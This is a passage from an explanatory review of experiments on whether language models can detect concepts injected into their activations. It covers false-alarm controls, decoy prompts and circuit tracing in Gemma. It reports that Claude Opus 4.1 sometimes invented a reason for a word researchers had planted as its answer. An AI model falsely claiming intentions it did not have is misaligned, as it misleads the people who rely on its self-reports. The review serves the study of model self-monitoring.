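Injecting "bread" might just make the model hallucinate that word in its prompt. To check this, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models could do both well above chance. But the second question doesn't require a model to notice the injection, since steering towards bread makes "bread" a likely answer to any request for a word. Lindsey doesn't find the result surprising.

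In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but he wrote "bread" as the model's answer himself. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. He then injected the concept of bread into the model's activations on the sentence, before the planted answer. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and in some answers it made up a reason for having said it. Injecting the matching word had more effect than injecting a random one, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the change. Injecting bread after the planted answer had no similar effect.

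The model's claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations. The claim was also false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. A simple explanation, similar to one Lindsey suggests, is that the model checks whether "bread" fits with what came before, and the injection makes it fit. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the layers, earlier than in the main experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

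Lindsey also asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. The models' activations resembled the aquarium direction more when he told them to think about aquariums, though some resemblance remained when he told them not to. Offering a reward worked about as well as an instruction. Lindsey says this kind of control may not require introspection. The instruction could mark the word as important, so that the model represents it more strongly while it writes.

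### Does injection just make models say yes?

An injection disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone might make it more likely to answer yes. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, since they lack the disturbance. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it didn't say yes any more often.

He also considered whether a model steered towards bread might say yes because that lets it talk about bread. In a variant of the prompt, a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

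Unrelated questions are a good control only if the model is somewhat uncertain of the answer. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 50. A 1% chance of "yes" would rise to about 34%. But a 0.01% chance, which the model might give when asked whether humans can breathe underwater, would rise to only 0.5%, and an experimenter would probably miss that. *Introspection or entropy?* tests models whose weights anyone can download on questions about injection and about unrelated facts, and argues that the models fail the criteria for introspection.

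Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the most thorough controls, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

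Like Lindsey, they found little general tendency to say yes to plain questions. They also found that, in the models' intermediate layers, injection mostly favoured "no" on these questions. This is good evidence against the possibility that injection pushed the models towards "yes" but the questions were too easy for this to change their answers.

Questions that sounded more like the original prompt gave a different result. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands and would do so on half the trials. Under a strong injection at one of the best layers, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers under the same injection. Without an injection, it always said no to that question.

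If we take the false alarm rate from the answers about hands, d′ at that layer falls from about 2.2 to about 0.65. The comparison is rough, because the 53.9% is an average over several strengths and the 29% comes from the strongest. But it shows that d′ depends heavily on which "yes" answers we count as false alarms.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that Qwen still said yes more often about injected thoughts than about hands or cows, and they take this to be consistent with some genuine access to its internal states. They may be right, but we would see the same ordering without any access if disturbing a model makes it readier to accept plausible claims in particular. An injected thought is more plausible than hands, because researchers can inject a concept into a model but can't give it hands.

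Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of another model's trial and asked whether that model had received an injection. They injected the concept into the model reading the transcript, which had no evidence of whether the other model had received one. For injections at many layers, the models still said yes about the other model roughly as often as about themselves. At some early layers, they said yes much more often about themselves, which Lederman and Mahowald at first took as evidence of direct access.

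They have since withdrawn this interpretation. The transcript made the prompt longer, and when they wrote an equally long version about Qwen itself, the "yes" rate at early layers was low again. In a short version about another model, the "yes" rate rose, though it often stayed below the rate for Qwen itself. So models may answer differently about themselves than about others, but the difference is smaller than it first seemed.

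### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Qwen claimed to detect up to 53.9% of injections, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% of coherent answers at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that a model names the right concept only because steering makes it likely to talk about that concept. Otherwise it guesses a default word, such as "apple". When they asked Qwen to name a word, with no injection, it gave "apple" a 97% chance. Llama gave it only 0.01%, so something else must explain why Llama often guesses "apple". Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

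A model with some access to an injected concept should at least make near misses, such as guessing "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, but this is partly a result of the grading. They told the grader to be very lenient and accept any guess close in meaning to the concept. "Toast" would probably have counted as correct, so the guesses marked wrong would be mostly unrelated words.

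Their other experiments give better evidence that detecting and naming are separate. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept they were about to inject, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. Depending on the layer, this increased Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Neither model falsely reported an injection when the odd word appeared without one, so the word alone wasn't enough to make them say yes.

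In another experiment, the injection stopped when Qwen began to answer. Qwen claimed to detect injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Right guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12. These results are what we would expect if Qwen says "apple" unless continued injection eventually pushes it towards the right word.

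Macar and Yang report that models get better at naming the concept as steering gets stronger, but at high strengths they make fewer coherent claims to have detected anything.

Lindsey finds a model's "yes" more impressive than its naming of the concept. Steered models usually talk about the concept, so he isn't surprised when a model does so after saying that there is an injected thought. How it noticed the injection still needs explaining. A person can similarly notice something without identifying it, for example by feeling that their heart is doing something odd but giving their usual heart rate when asked for a number.

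### A signal hidden behind denials

Models can also carry signs of an injection while answering no when asked about it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) showed this with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a smaller model tuned for programming. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply. They then switched the injection off and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. Any effect had to come from the stored results, because the injection had stopped and the text was the same with or without it.

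The experimenters began the model's answer with "The answer is" and calculated the probability that the next word would be "yes". This was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Someone who instead sampled a hundred answers would almost certainly have concluded that the model detected nothing.

The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It explained how earlier activations remain available to a language model and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

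The document seems to have let more of the signal reach the answer. If we treat the average probabilities as rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to about 2.2. If the document's encouragement had only lowered the model's criterion, making it more likely to answer yes with or without an injection, false alarms would have risen almost as much as hits.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to trace the signal through the model's layers. This technique converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Under injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, out of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in their larger models. On trials where the models denied an injection that had occurred, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often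 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection.

The model can't tell from the signal exactly what has happened to it. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely said that they had fine-tuned the model's weights, it did about as well as when they described the injection correctly. It often did better when they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". With this question and a meaningless filler document, its accuracy was 84%, averaged over trials with and without an injection. But a model could answer this question from the effect of the concept itself, much as a model steered towards love will say that it is thinking about love.

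Prompts also affect models differently. The informative document raised Qwen-32B's accuracy from 50% to 70% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 75% to 38%. Since 50% is chance, Llama was then more likely to say yes when there was no injection than when there was one. Two researchers who each tried only one prompt on one model could easily have reached opposite conclusions about what such a document does.

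Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also checked whether injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" regardless of the question. On questions with obvious answers, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points. On questions that often confuse people, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed the probability by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions the change was larger than on the question about injection. Disturbance from injection may therefore explain some of the effect when the model is unsure, but it's unlikely to explain all of the 39-point rise with the informative document.

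When the model had to choose from a list of nine concepts, it often picked the one the experimenters had injected. Under the best prompt, measured with the logit lens, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "truth" 86% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by the same researchers, reports that the model struggles to identify the concept without any support.

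This seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection doesn't depend on the content. In Qwen-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of .68), which suggests a shared ability. But in two larger models, the correlations were only about .2 and not significant. Lederman and Mahowald argue that correct choices from a list show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The model may choose "programming" because something about programming is still active, just as a word you have recently read comes to mind more easily.

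### Trained denials and borrowed descriptions

Mia's heartbeat counts came from a belief about her heart rate. A language model's reports about itself can similarly come from what training taught it about how an AI should talk about itself. If a model has learned to deny having thoughts, it may say no when asked about an injection, whatever its activations are. If it has learned how people describe their feelings, it may describe an injection in detail without detecting any of those details.

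Training can greatly change what models say about minds. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Keeling, 2026) reports that safety fine-tuning makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. Removing the activation direction associated with refusing requests reversed this, as did steering with a direction for consciousness. These changes also affected the models' answers about religion, hope and well-being, but not their ability to reason about other people's mental states. A model's denial that it has a mind can therefore reflect how developers trained it, so the denial is weak evidence about what is going on inside. These results don't show whether such denials are true.

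*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, tested whether refusal training also keeps models from reporting injections. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, according to a summary by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

The table compares this result with the earlier ones. It uses a false alarm rate of 0.5% where an experiment had no false alarms, and the Qwen-32B figures are average probabilities. The experiments define a hit in different ways, so comparisons within a model are more informative than comparisons between models.

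| Model and condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | 0.5% (assumed) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-32B, informative document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 27B, unaltered | 10.8% | 0.5% (assumed) | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 | 0.55 |

Removing the refusal direction from Gemma mostly lowered its criterion for answering yes. Its hit rate rose almost sixfold, but its d′ rose only from about 1.3 to 1.8, and part of that rise depends on the assumed false alarm rate. Telling people to count only the heartbeats they really feel may instead raise their criterion for reporting one.

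Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may teach models to deny an injection, but it may also give them the ability to report one, or at least bring that ability out. Lindsey tested some models that had not yet gone through post-training, and they raised many false alarms and did no better than chance. He also tested versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some of these often said yes without an injection, though three of them still said yes significantly more often with one. Macar and colleagues found that detection is strongest when a post-trained model answers as the assistant.

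The kind of post-training could matter too. *Same size, different mind* reports the effect in a 32-billion-parameter model tuned for code but not in one of the same size tuned for chat. Training for conversation may teach a model to deny having thoughts, which would explain the difference, but two models are too few to show this. The experiment at first found no effect in any model because the injections were the wrong strength. A negative result can therefore be caused by the test rather than the model, as Paul's was on the two-choice heartbeat task.

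Pearson-Vogel and colleagues give two other possible reasons why the "yes" signal fades in the last layers. Human text rarely describes an AI that notices changes to its own activations, so "yes" may be an unlikely continuation. Or the question may be so unusual that the model falls back on a cautious answer. They haven't tested any of these explanations.

When models report an injected concept, they usually add details that no one can check. Opus 4.1 wrote of constellations "appearing vividly" and described an injection of "poetry" as a gentle intrusion. Lindsey verified only that a concept had been injected and which one it was. He warns that the model may have made up the rest, perhaps following hints in the prompt, where it had already read that someone might put a thought in its mind.

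Lindsey also injected random vectors with no known meaning. Opus 4.1 detected them only at a much higher strength than concept vectors, and even then it reported an injected thought on only 9 of 100 trials. It detected reversed concept vectors about as readily as the originals. With both random and reversed vectors, the thoughts it reported, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the content of these thoughts but thinks the detection may have been genuine.

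This matters because people may take the details as testimony. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes that the more evidence we have that a system introspects robustly, the more we might expect to rely on what it tells us about its feelings. But correctly reporting "bread" doesn't show that a model can tell whether the thought felt intrusive. It may describe an intrusion only because its training data includes people's descriptions of intrusive thoughts.

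### Results across more models

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the published experiments on a wide range of models. It appeared on 4 December 2026 on the blog of Eleos AI, a group that studies whether AI systems could have welfare. Shiller examined how accurate answers relate to denials that come from a model's idea of itself as an AI. He also tested how far explanations other than introspection could account for the results.

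Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. This fits the effects of prompt length, doubtful questions and trained denials in the earlier experiments. Shiller is familiar with the method, since Lindsey credits him with inspiring one of the control experiments.

Shiller's conclusion depends partly on his assumption that we shouldn't take introspection for granted as a likely result of how developers train language models today. Given that assumption, an ordinary explanation that covers most of the evidence is a good reason for doubt. Someone who expects capable models to develop some self-monitoring, perhaps because it helps them catch their own mistakes, could accept the same results and be less sceptical. Shiller says that definitive conclusions are not yet possible.

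He also can't directly test the models most likely to have the ability. Injecting a concept requires access to a model's activations, and companies such as Anthropic don't give outsiders that access to their best models. An explanation that works for Qwen or Llama may not work for Claude. For instance, Qwen's readiness to say it could feel its hands is a problem for Qwen's results, but nobody outside Anthropic can inject a concept into Opus 4.1 and ask whether it can feel its hands.

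Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the 20% figure for Opus 4.1 is weak evidence about the company's current models. He expected the ability to improve as models became more capable, but the models he compared differed in many ways besides capability.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use a new technique to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They argue that models keep a small set of internal representations available for report, alongside much more processing that is not. This might help explain why a model can name an injected concept, but reporting a concept is different from detecting that someone put it there. Shiller argues that because ordinary explanations account for similar results in open models, researchers inside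 the companies need to show that their own models are different.

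## Forced-choice and decoy tests of injection

When researchers ask a model whether it detects an injected thought, the injection may raise the rate of "yes" answers just by disturbing the model. In a forced-choice test, researchers avoid this problem by telling the model there is an injection and asking where it is. But the model could still find the injection by detecting something unusual. Researchers can check for this with decoys, which are unusual trials without an injection.

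### Why ask where the injection is?

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Victor Godet, a physicist at the French research organisation CNRS, reports that a model asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 always answered no without steering but sometimes answered yes with it. He argues that strong steering pushes the scores for "yes" and "no" closer together, so a confident "no" becomes closer to a random answer.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured this effect in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, the score for "yes" was 3.96 points below the score for "no", which gives "yes" about a 2% chance if those are the only options. Their strongest injection at the first layer raised the score for "yes" by 3.19 points, which increased its chance to about 32%.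 After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy at detecting this injection was 97.3%.

The same injection raised the score for "yes" by 3.22 points on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the average difference between the two kinds of question was only 0.01 points. Hahami and colleagues conclude that a general shift towards "yes" explains all of the model's apparent success.

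The two shifts match surprisingly closely. *Introspection or entropy?* studies 14 open models and attributes the size of these shifts to how confident the model is in its answer before the injection. Control questions that the model finds harder might therefore give a different result. Still, this experiment shows that a small model can score almost perfectly without detecting anything.

A general shift can't help when the model has to choose between five numbered sentences. If the scores for the five numbers are *s*₁ to *s*₅, the chance of choosing sentence *i* is

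P(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₅)]

Adding the same amount to every option's score doesn't change the answer, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) makes this point about a greater readiness to say "yes", which doesn't favour any of the numbered options because none of them is a "yes". Guessing also has a known accuracy, 20% here and 50% in the two-choice heartbeat task.

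### Godet's localisation test

In *Introspection via localization*, Godet (2025) told models that he could inject thoughts into their minds, then showed them five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." He wrote the start of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply the number.

For each trial, Godet picked five sentences at random from a list of 100 and one concept direction from a set of 50. He injected the concept into every token of the first sentence and recorded the model's answer, then did the same with each of the other four sentences. A model that always answers "3", whether by default or because the concept pushes it towards "3", is therefore right exactly one time in five.

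Godet tested many open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, collecting 500 predictions from each. He injected the concept a quarter of the way through the layers. Accuracy rose above chance at about a billion parameters and increased steadily with size. He also tried injecting the concept at each of the 62 layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B. When he injected it at the 18th layer, the model was right 98% of the time.

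That is 49 out of 50 predictions, since Godet ran only ten trials at each layer. The model's true accuracy there is probably a little lower, because he picked the best of 62 results. But a model that guessed would essentially never get 49 out of 50.

Godet had been sceptical about introspection in language models, and this result changed his mind. He suggests that models can detect injections better than Lindsey's yes-or-no experiment implies, but are biased against reporting them. That would fit the "yes" signals that other researchers found in the middle layers of models that answered no. However, Godet wrote the "yes" himself, so his test can't show whether a model would have detected anything without being told.

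Hahami and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with ten sentences, so chance was 10%. The model reached 88% at the best combination of layer and injection strength. It did well only when they injected the concept into the first few of its 32 layers. From about the twelfth layer on, it did no better than chance.

To find out why, Hahami and colleagues looked at the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. In a version with five sentences, they injected a concept into one sentence at an early layer. Every time, all 32 heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The model then needed many more layers to turn this into an answer, while the effect of the injection gradually faded. A late injection leaves too few layers for this. They think the model is using the general mechanisms it uses to process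 ordinary text, rather than a special ability to introspect.

### Judging strength and counting concepts

Hahami and colleagues also injected one concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths, so a preference for either sentence would cancel out. The model was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and again only early injections worked.

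An earlier version of their paper, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, used a less careful test. The model had to rate a single injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong, and it was right up to 70% of the time, against 25% by chance. But a general disturbance could produce this result if larger disturbances made the model choose words further up the scale. Swapping the strengths of two injections rules that out. The two versions' results also differ on layers, since in the earlier version the model rated strength more accurately when the injection was at a later layer.

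In the earlier version, results depended heavily on the wording of the question. With Lindsey's prompt, the model succeeded in at most 20% of trials, about as often as Claude Opus 4.1. When the researchers simply asked whether they had injected a concept, it was right 60% of the time in one format and 56% in another, where chance is 50%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 20%, because a model that always answers no would get 50% on the simple question and 0% on Lindsey's.

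When the researchers injected two concepts and asked how many there were, the model never answered "two". It may have been unable to tell the concepts apart, or it may rarely choose that answer regardless of how many concepts are injected.

### Is the model just picking the odd one out?

If an injection makes a sentence seem strange, a model could pick out that sentence without detecting the injection itself. Similarly, you might guess which of five letters someone had opened from its crumpled envelope, without having seen anyone open it.

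When Godet asked models which sentence they preferred, they chose the altered one no more often than chance, so an injection doesn't make models choose the altered sentence whatever the question. But a reader of *Introspection via localization* found that Qwen 2.5 14B chose the altered sentence 90% of the time when asked which sentence was most abstract, compared with 89% for the original question. The reader pointed out that Godet had built his directions from pairs like "dog" and "animal", so the injections may have made the sentences seem more abstract.

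Godet replied that this confirms some introspective awareness, since an injected thought might well seem abstract or out of place. The words stay the same, so the choice depends on the model's activations. But so does judging whether an ordinary sentence is abstract, and nobody would call that introspection.

Another reader changed the text of one sentence instead of injecting anything. Qwen picked that sentence as the location of the injected thought 100% of the time when it had typos and 92% of the time when it was in capital letters. These answers aren't unreasonable, because the prompt had already committed the model to saying that there was an injected thought somewhere.

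The reader then put a real injection in one sentence and typos in another. Qwen chose the typos 94% of the time and the injection 6%. Warning it that one sentence might be a decoy made almost no difference. It did better when the decoy was a sentence in French, choosing the injection 60% of the time and the French 37%. So Qwen can often find an injection, but sufficiently odd text elsewhere leads it to choose the wrong sentence.

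Zou and colleagues gave models a way to say that nothing had happened. They showed each model ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none". These are the averages over six sets of labels:

| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
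| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are probably higher than they would be for typical concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model located most reliably. The results also depended heavily on the labels. With the digits 0 to 9 in order, Llama correctly answered "none" on 70% of trials without an injection, but this fell to 13% when the researchers shuffled the digits. Offering "none" as an option lets researchers count false alarms, but it also lets a model's tendency to report something affect the results again.

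In one control, Zou and colleagues replaced a token with the concept word itself and injected nothing. The models rarely chose that word, so its presence alone doesn't explain their success. But an ordinary word in a list of ten is a much weaker decoy than a sentence full of typos.

In another control, they injected random directions of the same size as the concepts. The models located fewer than 10% of these injections. This shows that the size of the change alone wasn't enough to produce the right answer, although a model can score below 10% just by answering "none".

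### A trace that is easy to read

An injection might also be easy to find because it leaves an obvious trace. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested this on OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. They injected a direction into one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

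| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model already contained the information but couldn't report it. By the end of pretraining, it usually could, without any post-training. Rubin and colleagues used very strong injections, adding to the first layer a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector. When they injected at the seventh layer instead, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

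Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. In a separate experiment on random networks, the researchers removed the question and the instructions and doubled the injection strength. A probe could still identify the sentence 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens of text, compared with 10.9% without an injection. Attention therefore carries some trace of the injection forward even without training.

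A model that locates an injection may therefore only have learned to read a very clear signal. Its success doesn't show that it could report other things about its processing, such as why it chose an answer. Rubin and colleagues add that they don't know whether the model uses the same signal as the probe, so their result doesn't rule out introspection.

### A prompt that makes the model obsessed

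In Lindsey's original experiment, a model's state was unusual on exactly the trials that had an injection. A model that could tell only that its state was unusual would therefore give the same answers as one that could detect injections. Singh and colleagues designed a decoy to distinguish these two abilities.

In the "gaslight" condition, before describing the experiment, the researchers used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with something, such as sushi, couldn't stop thinking about it, and had to bring it up in every response. They didn't alter the model's activations directly, but reading about sushi changes them too. To tell a decoy from an injection, a model would need to work out whether the text explains its preoccupation with sushi.

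Singh and colleagues used 32 concepts, from olives to vagueness. They tried injecting at several layers and strengths, and reported the combination at which each model detected injections best. In the two-way version, the model had to say whether the researcher had injected a thought, and the correct answer for a decoy was no.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result. They detected a fair share of the injections and raised very few false alarms when nothing had happened. Llama did considerably better than Lindsey's Claude models. But both models also labelled decoys as injections. Three other models gave these results:

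| Model | Said "injected" when nothing happened | Said "injected" after an injection | Said "injected" after a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often for decoys as for real injections. If we count its reports on decoys as false alarms, its d′ is about −1.2. The first two columns alone make it look like a cautious but accurate detector, because they show no false alarms. Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever reported anything, so we can learn little from its results.

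The two-way version is slightly unfair to the models, because a paragraph telling a model to obsess over sushi might reasonably count as the researcher's way of putting a thought into its mind. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a three-way version, telling the model in the prompt that the researcher might inject a thought, manipulate the prompt or do nothing, each on a third of trials.

None of the models could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Llama 3.1 8B was close to guessing, Gemma failed, and Qwen2.5 72B again reported almost nothing. With the main wording, Llama 3.1 70B was near chance and chose "injection" too often. A more conversational wording gave these results for the same model:

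| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Decoy prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model usually reported some kind of manipulation, but it was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to an injection. When it reported manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a decoy. This difference is slight evidence that the model could tell the two apart, though far from reliably.

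In the last row, the prompt openly told Llama to be obsessed with a concept, yet more than half the time Llama said that nothing had happened. It reported prompt manipulation only slightly more often than when the prompt was normal. The answer was in the text of the prompt, so Llama may not have understood what "prompt manipulation" meant. This is like failing the vibration check before the heartbeat dial task, and it makes Llama's three-way result weaker evidence about what it can detect inside itself.

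The two-way results are more persuasive, because models that passed Lindsey's test also reported injections that hadn't happened. A general sensitivity to anything irregular would explain both results. Singh and colleagues conclude that detecting injections in a two-way test isn't enough to show introspection. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to separate injections from decoys.

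### Is noticing an anomaly a kind of self-monitoring?

A person can perceive their heart racing without knowing whether coffee, fear or illness is the cause. Similarly, a model might notice that it is preoccupied with sushi without knowing whether the text or a researcher caused this. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspective access.

Singh and colleagues agree that a model could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. A model that fails to separate injections from decoys may therefore still monitor itself, but the failure counts against the narrower claim that its reports track interventions on its activations in particular. This claim matters if we want models to warn us about tampering. A model that warns us about both injections and strange prompts might be useful, but we couldn't tell from the warning alone whether anyone had altered its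 activations.

The comparison with a racing heart also assumes that the model detects its own state. After an injection, a report of a thought could come from such detection, because the text contains no clue to the injection. With a decoy, the model might give the same report simply because it has read an odd instruction.

Passing the three-way test would not show that a model represents its own states either. If injections were the only thing that made activation vectors unusually long, a model could get every trial right by combining Singh and colleagues' simple alarm with a second detector for instructions to obsess over something. Neither requires second-order representation. To find out whether a model works this way, researchers have to trace how it arrives at its answer.

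## Tracing the circuits between state and report

Mia reports 41 heartbeats without feeling any of them, and someone who felt 41 could give the same answer. A psychologist can't distinguish the two people by their scores, or trace the signal from the heart to the number each person reports. Researchers can trace the path from a language model's internal state to its report, because they can record every intermediate number the model computes and replace any of them.

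The usual method is activation patching. Researchers run the same prompt with and without an injected concept, then copy one component's output from one run into the other. If copying the output from the run without an injection into the injected run stops the model from reporting an injection, the report depended on that component. If copying in the other direction makes the model report an injection, the component can cause a false report by itself. Researchers call a connected set of such components a circuit.

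### How an injection weakens "no"

Macar and colleagues traced the route from state to report in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Using Lindsey's prompt, they injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injected thought on about 38% of these trials and never on trials without an injection. They numbered the trials from 1 to 10, but some other numbers cause false alarms, and "Trial 30" reliably makes the model report an injected thought about apples. Detection rates ranged from 100% for garlic and 97% for trees to zero for silk, mirrors and 61 other concepts.

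The direction for garlic may happen to point towards "yes", but a single "yes" direction explains only some of the detections. The researchers took the average difference between the vectors for well-detected and poorly detected concepts, then swapped between the two groups the part of each vector that lies along this difference. If that part explained every detection, the swap would have turned hits into misses and misses into hits. Detection of the well-detected concepts fell only from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the rest of the vectors instead lowered it about as much, to 44.4%. The researchers also subtracted one well-detected concept from another and steered with the result, then with its exact opposite. At most one of two opposites can point towards "yes", but the model detected both in 23.3% of pairs.

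No single attention head made much difference. The important components were MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each position separately. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component.

An MLP's output mixes many signals. To separate them, the researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP with a large number of simpler features. They found two groups of features that matter:

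- Evidence carriers are most common just after the injection layer, and their activity rises with the strength of the injection. Some respond to particular topics, such as a carrier for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts.
- Gates are in layers 45 to 61 and push the model towards answering "No". They are typically most active when there is no injection.

An injected concept activates many carriers, each of which slightly suppresses the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model can report the injection. Strong steering in either direction turns off the most important gate, which helps explain how two opposite vectors can both lead to a report.

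The table shows what happened when they changed each group. A reset returns features to their values without an injection.

| Change | Reports of an injection before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, up to 200 gates reset | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Injection, 441,000 carriers reset | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| No injection, gates given their injected values | 0% | up to 25.1% |
| No injection, carriers given their injected values | 0% | about 10.5% |

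The last two rows show false alarms that the researchers created. Their rate stayed below the normal hit rate, so these features are probably not the whole route. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity, which confirms that the carriers normally suppress it. Resetting the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference. The model seems to report an injection because the push towards "No" weakens, not because a push towards "Yes" grows.

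Naming the concept depends much less on the gates. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate.

In ordinary text, the main gate is active just before emphatic refusals and denials, such as "can't say no" and "a resounding NO", so it doesn't look specialized for detecting injections. If injections weaken a general tendency to answer no, they might also make a model say yes to other doubtful questions, as Qwen did when researchers asked whether it could feel its hands. Macar and colleagues think their results are hard to reconcile with a general push towards "yes", and the response to opposite directions is good evidence that the route is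 more complicated than that. But unrelated questions could still share the last step of the route. Recording the gates while an injected model answers such questions would help show whether they do.

### Which training stage creates the ability

The base version of Gemma, before post-training, fails because it reports injections indiscriminately, on 42.3% of trials without one and roughly 40% of trials with one. Its main gate responds much more weakly to injections, and resetting any single component has no meaningful effect.

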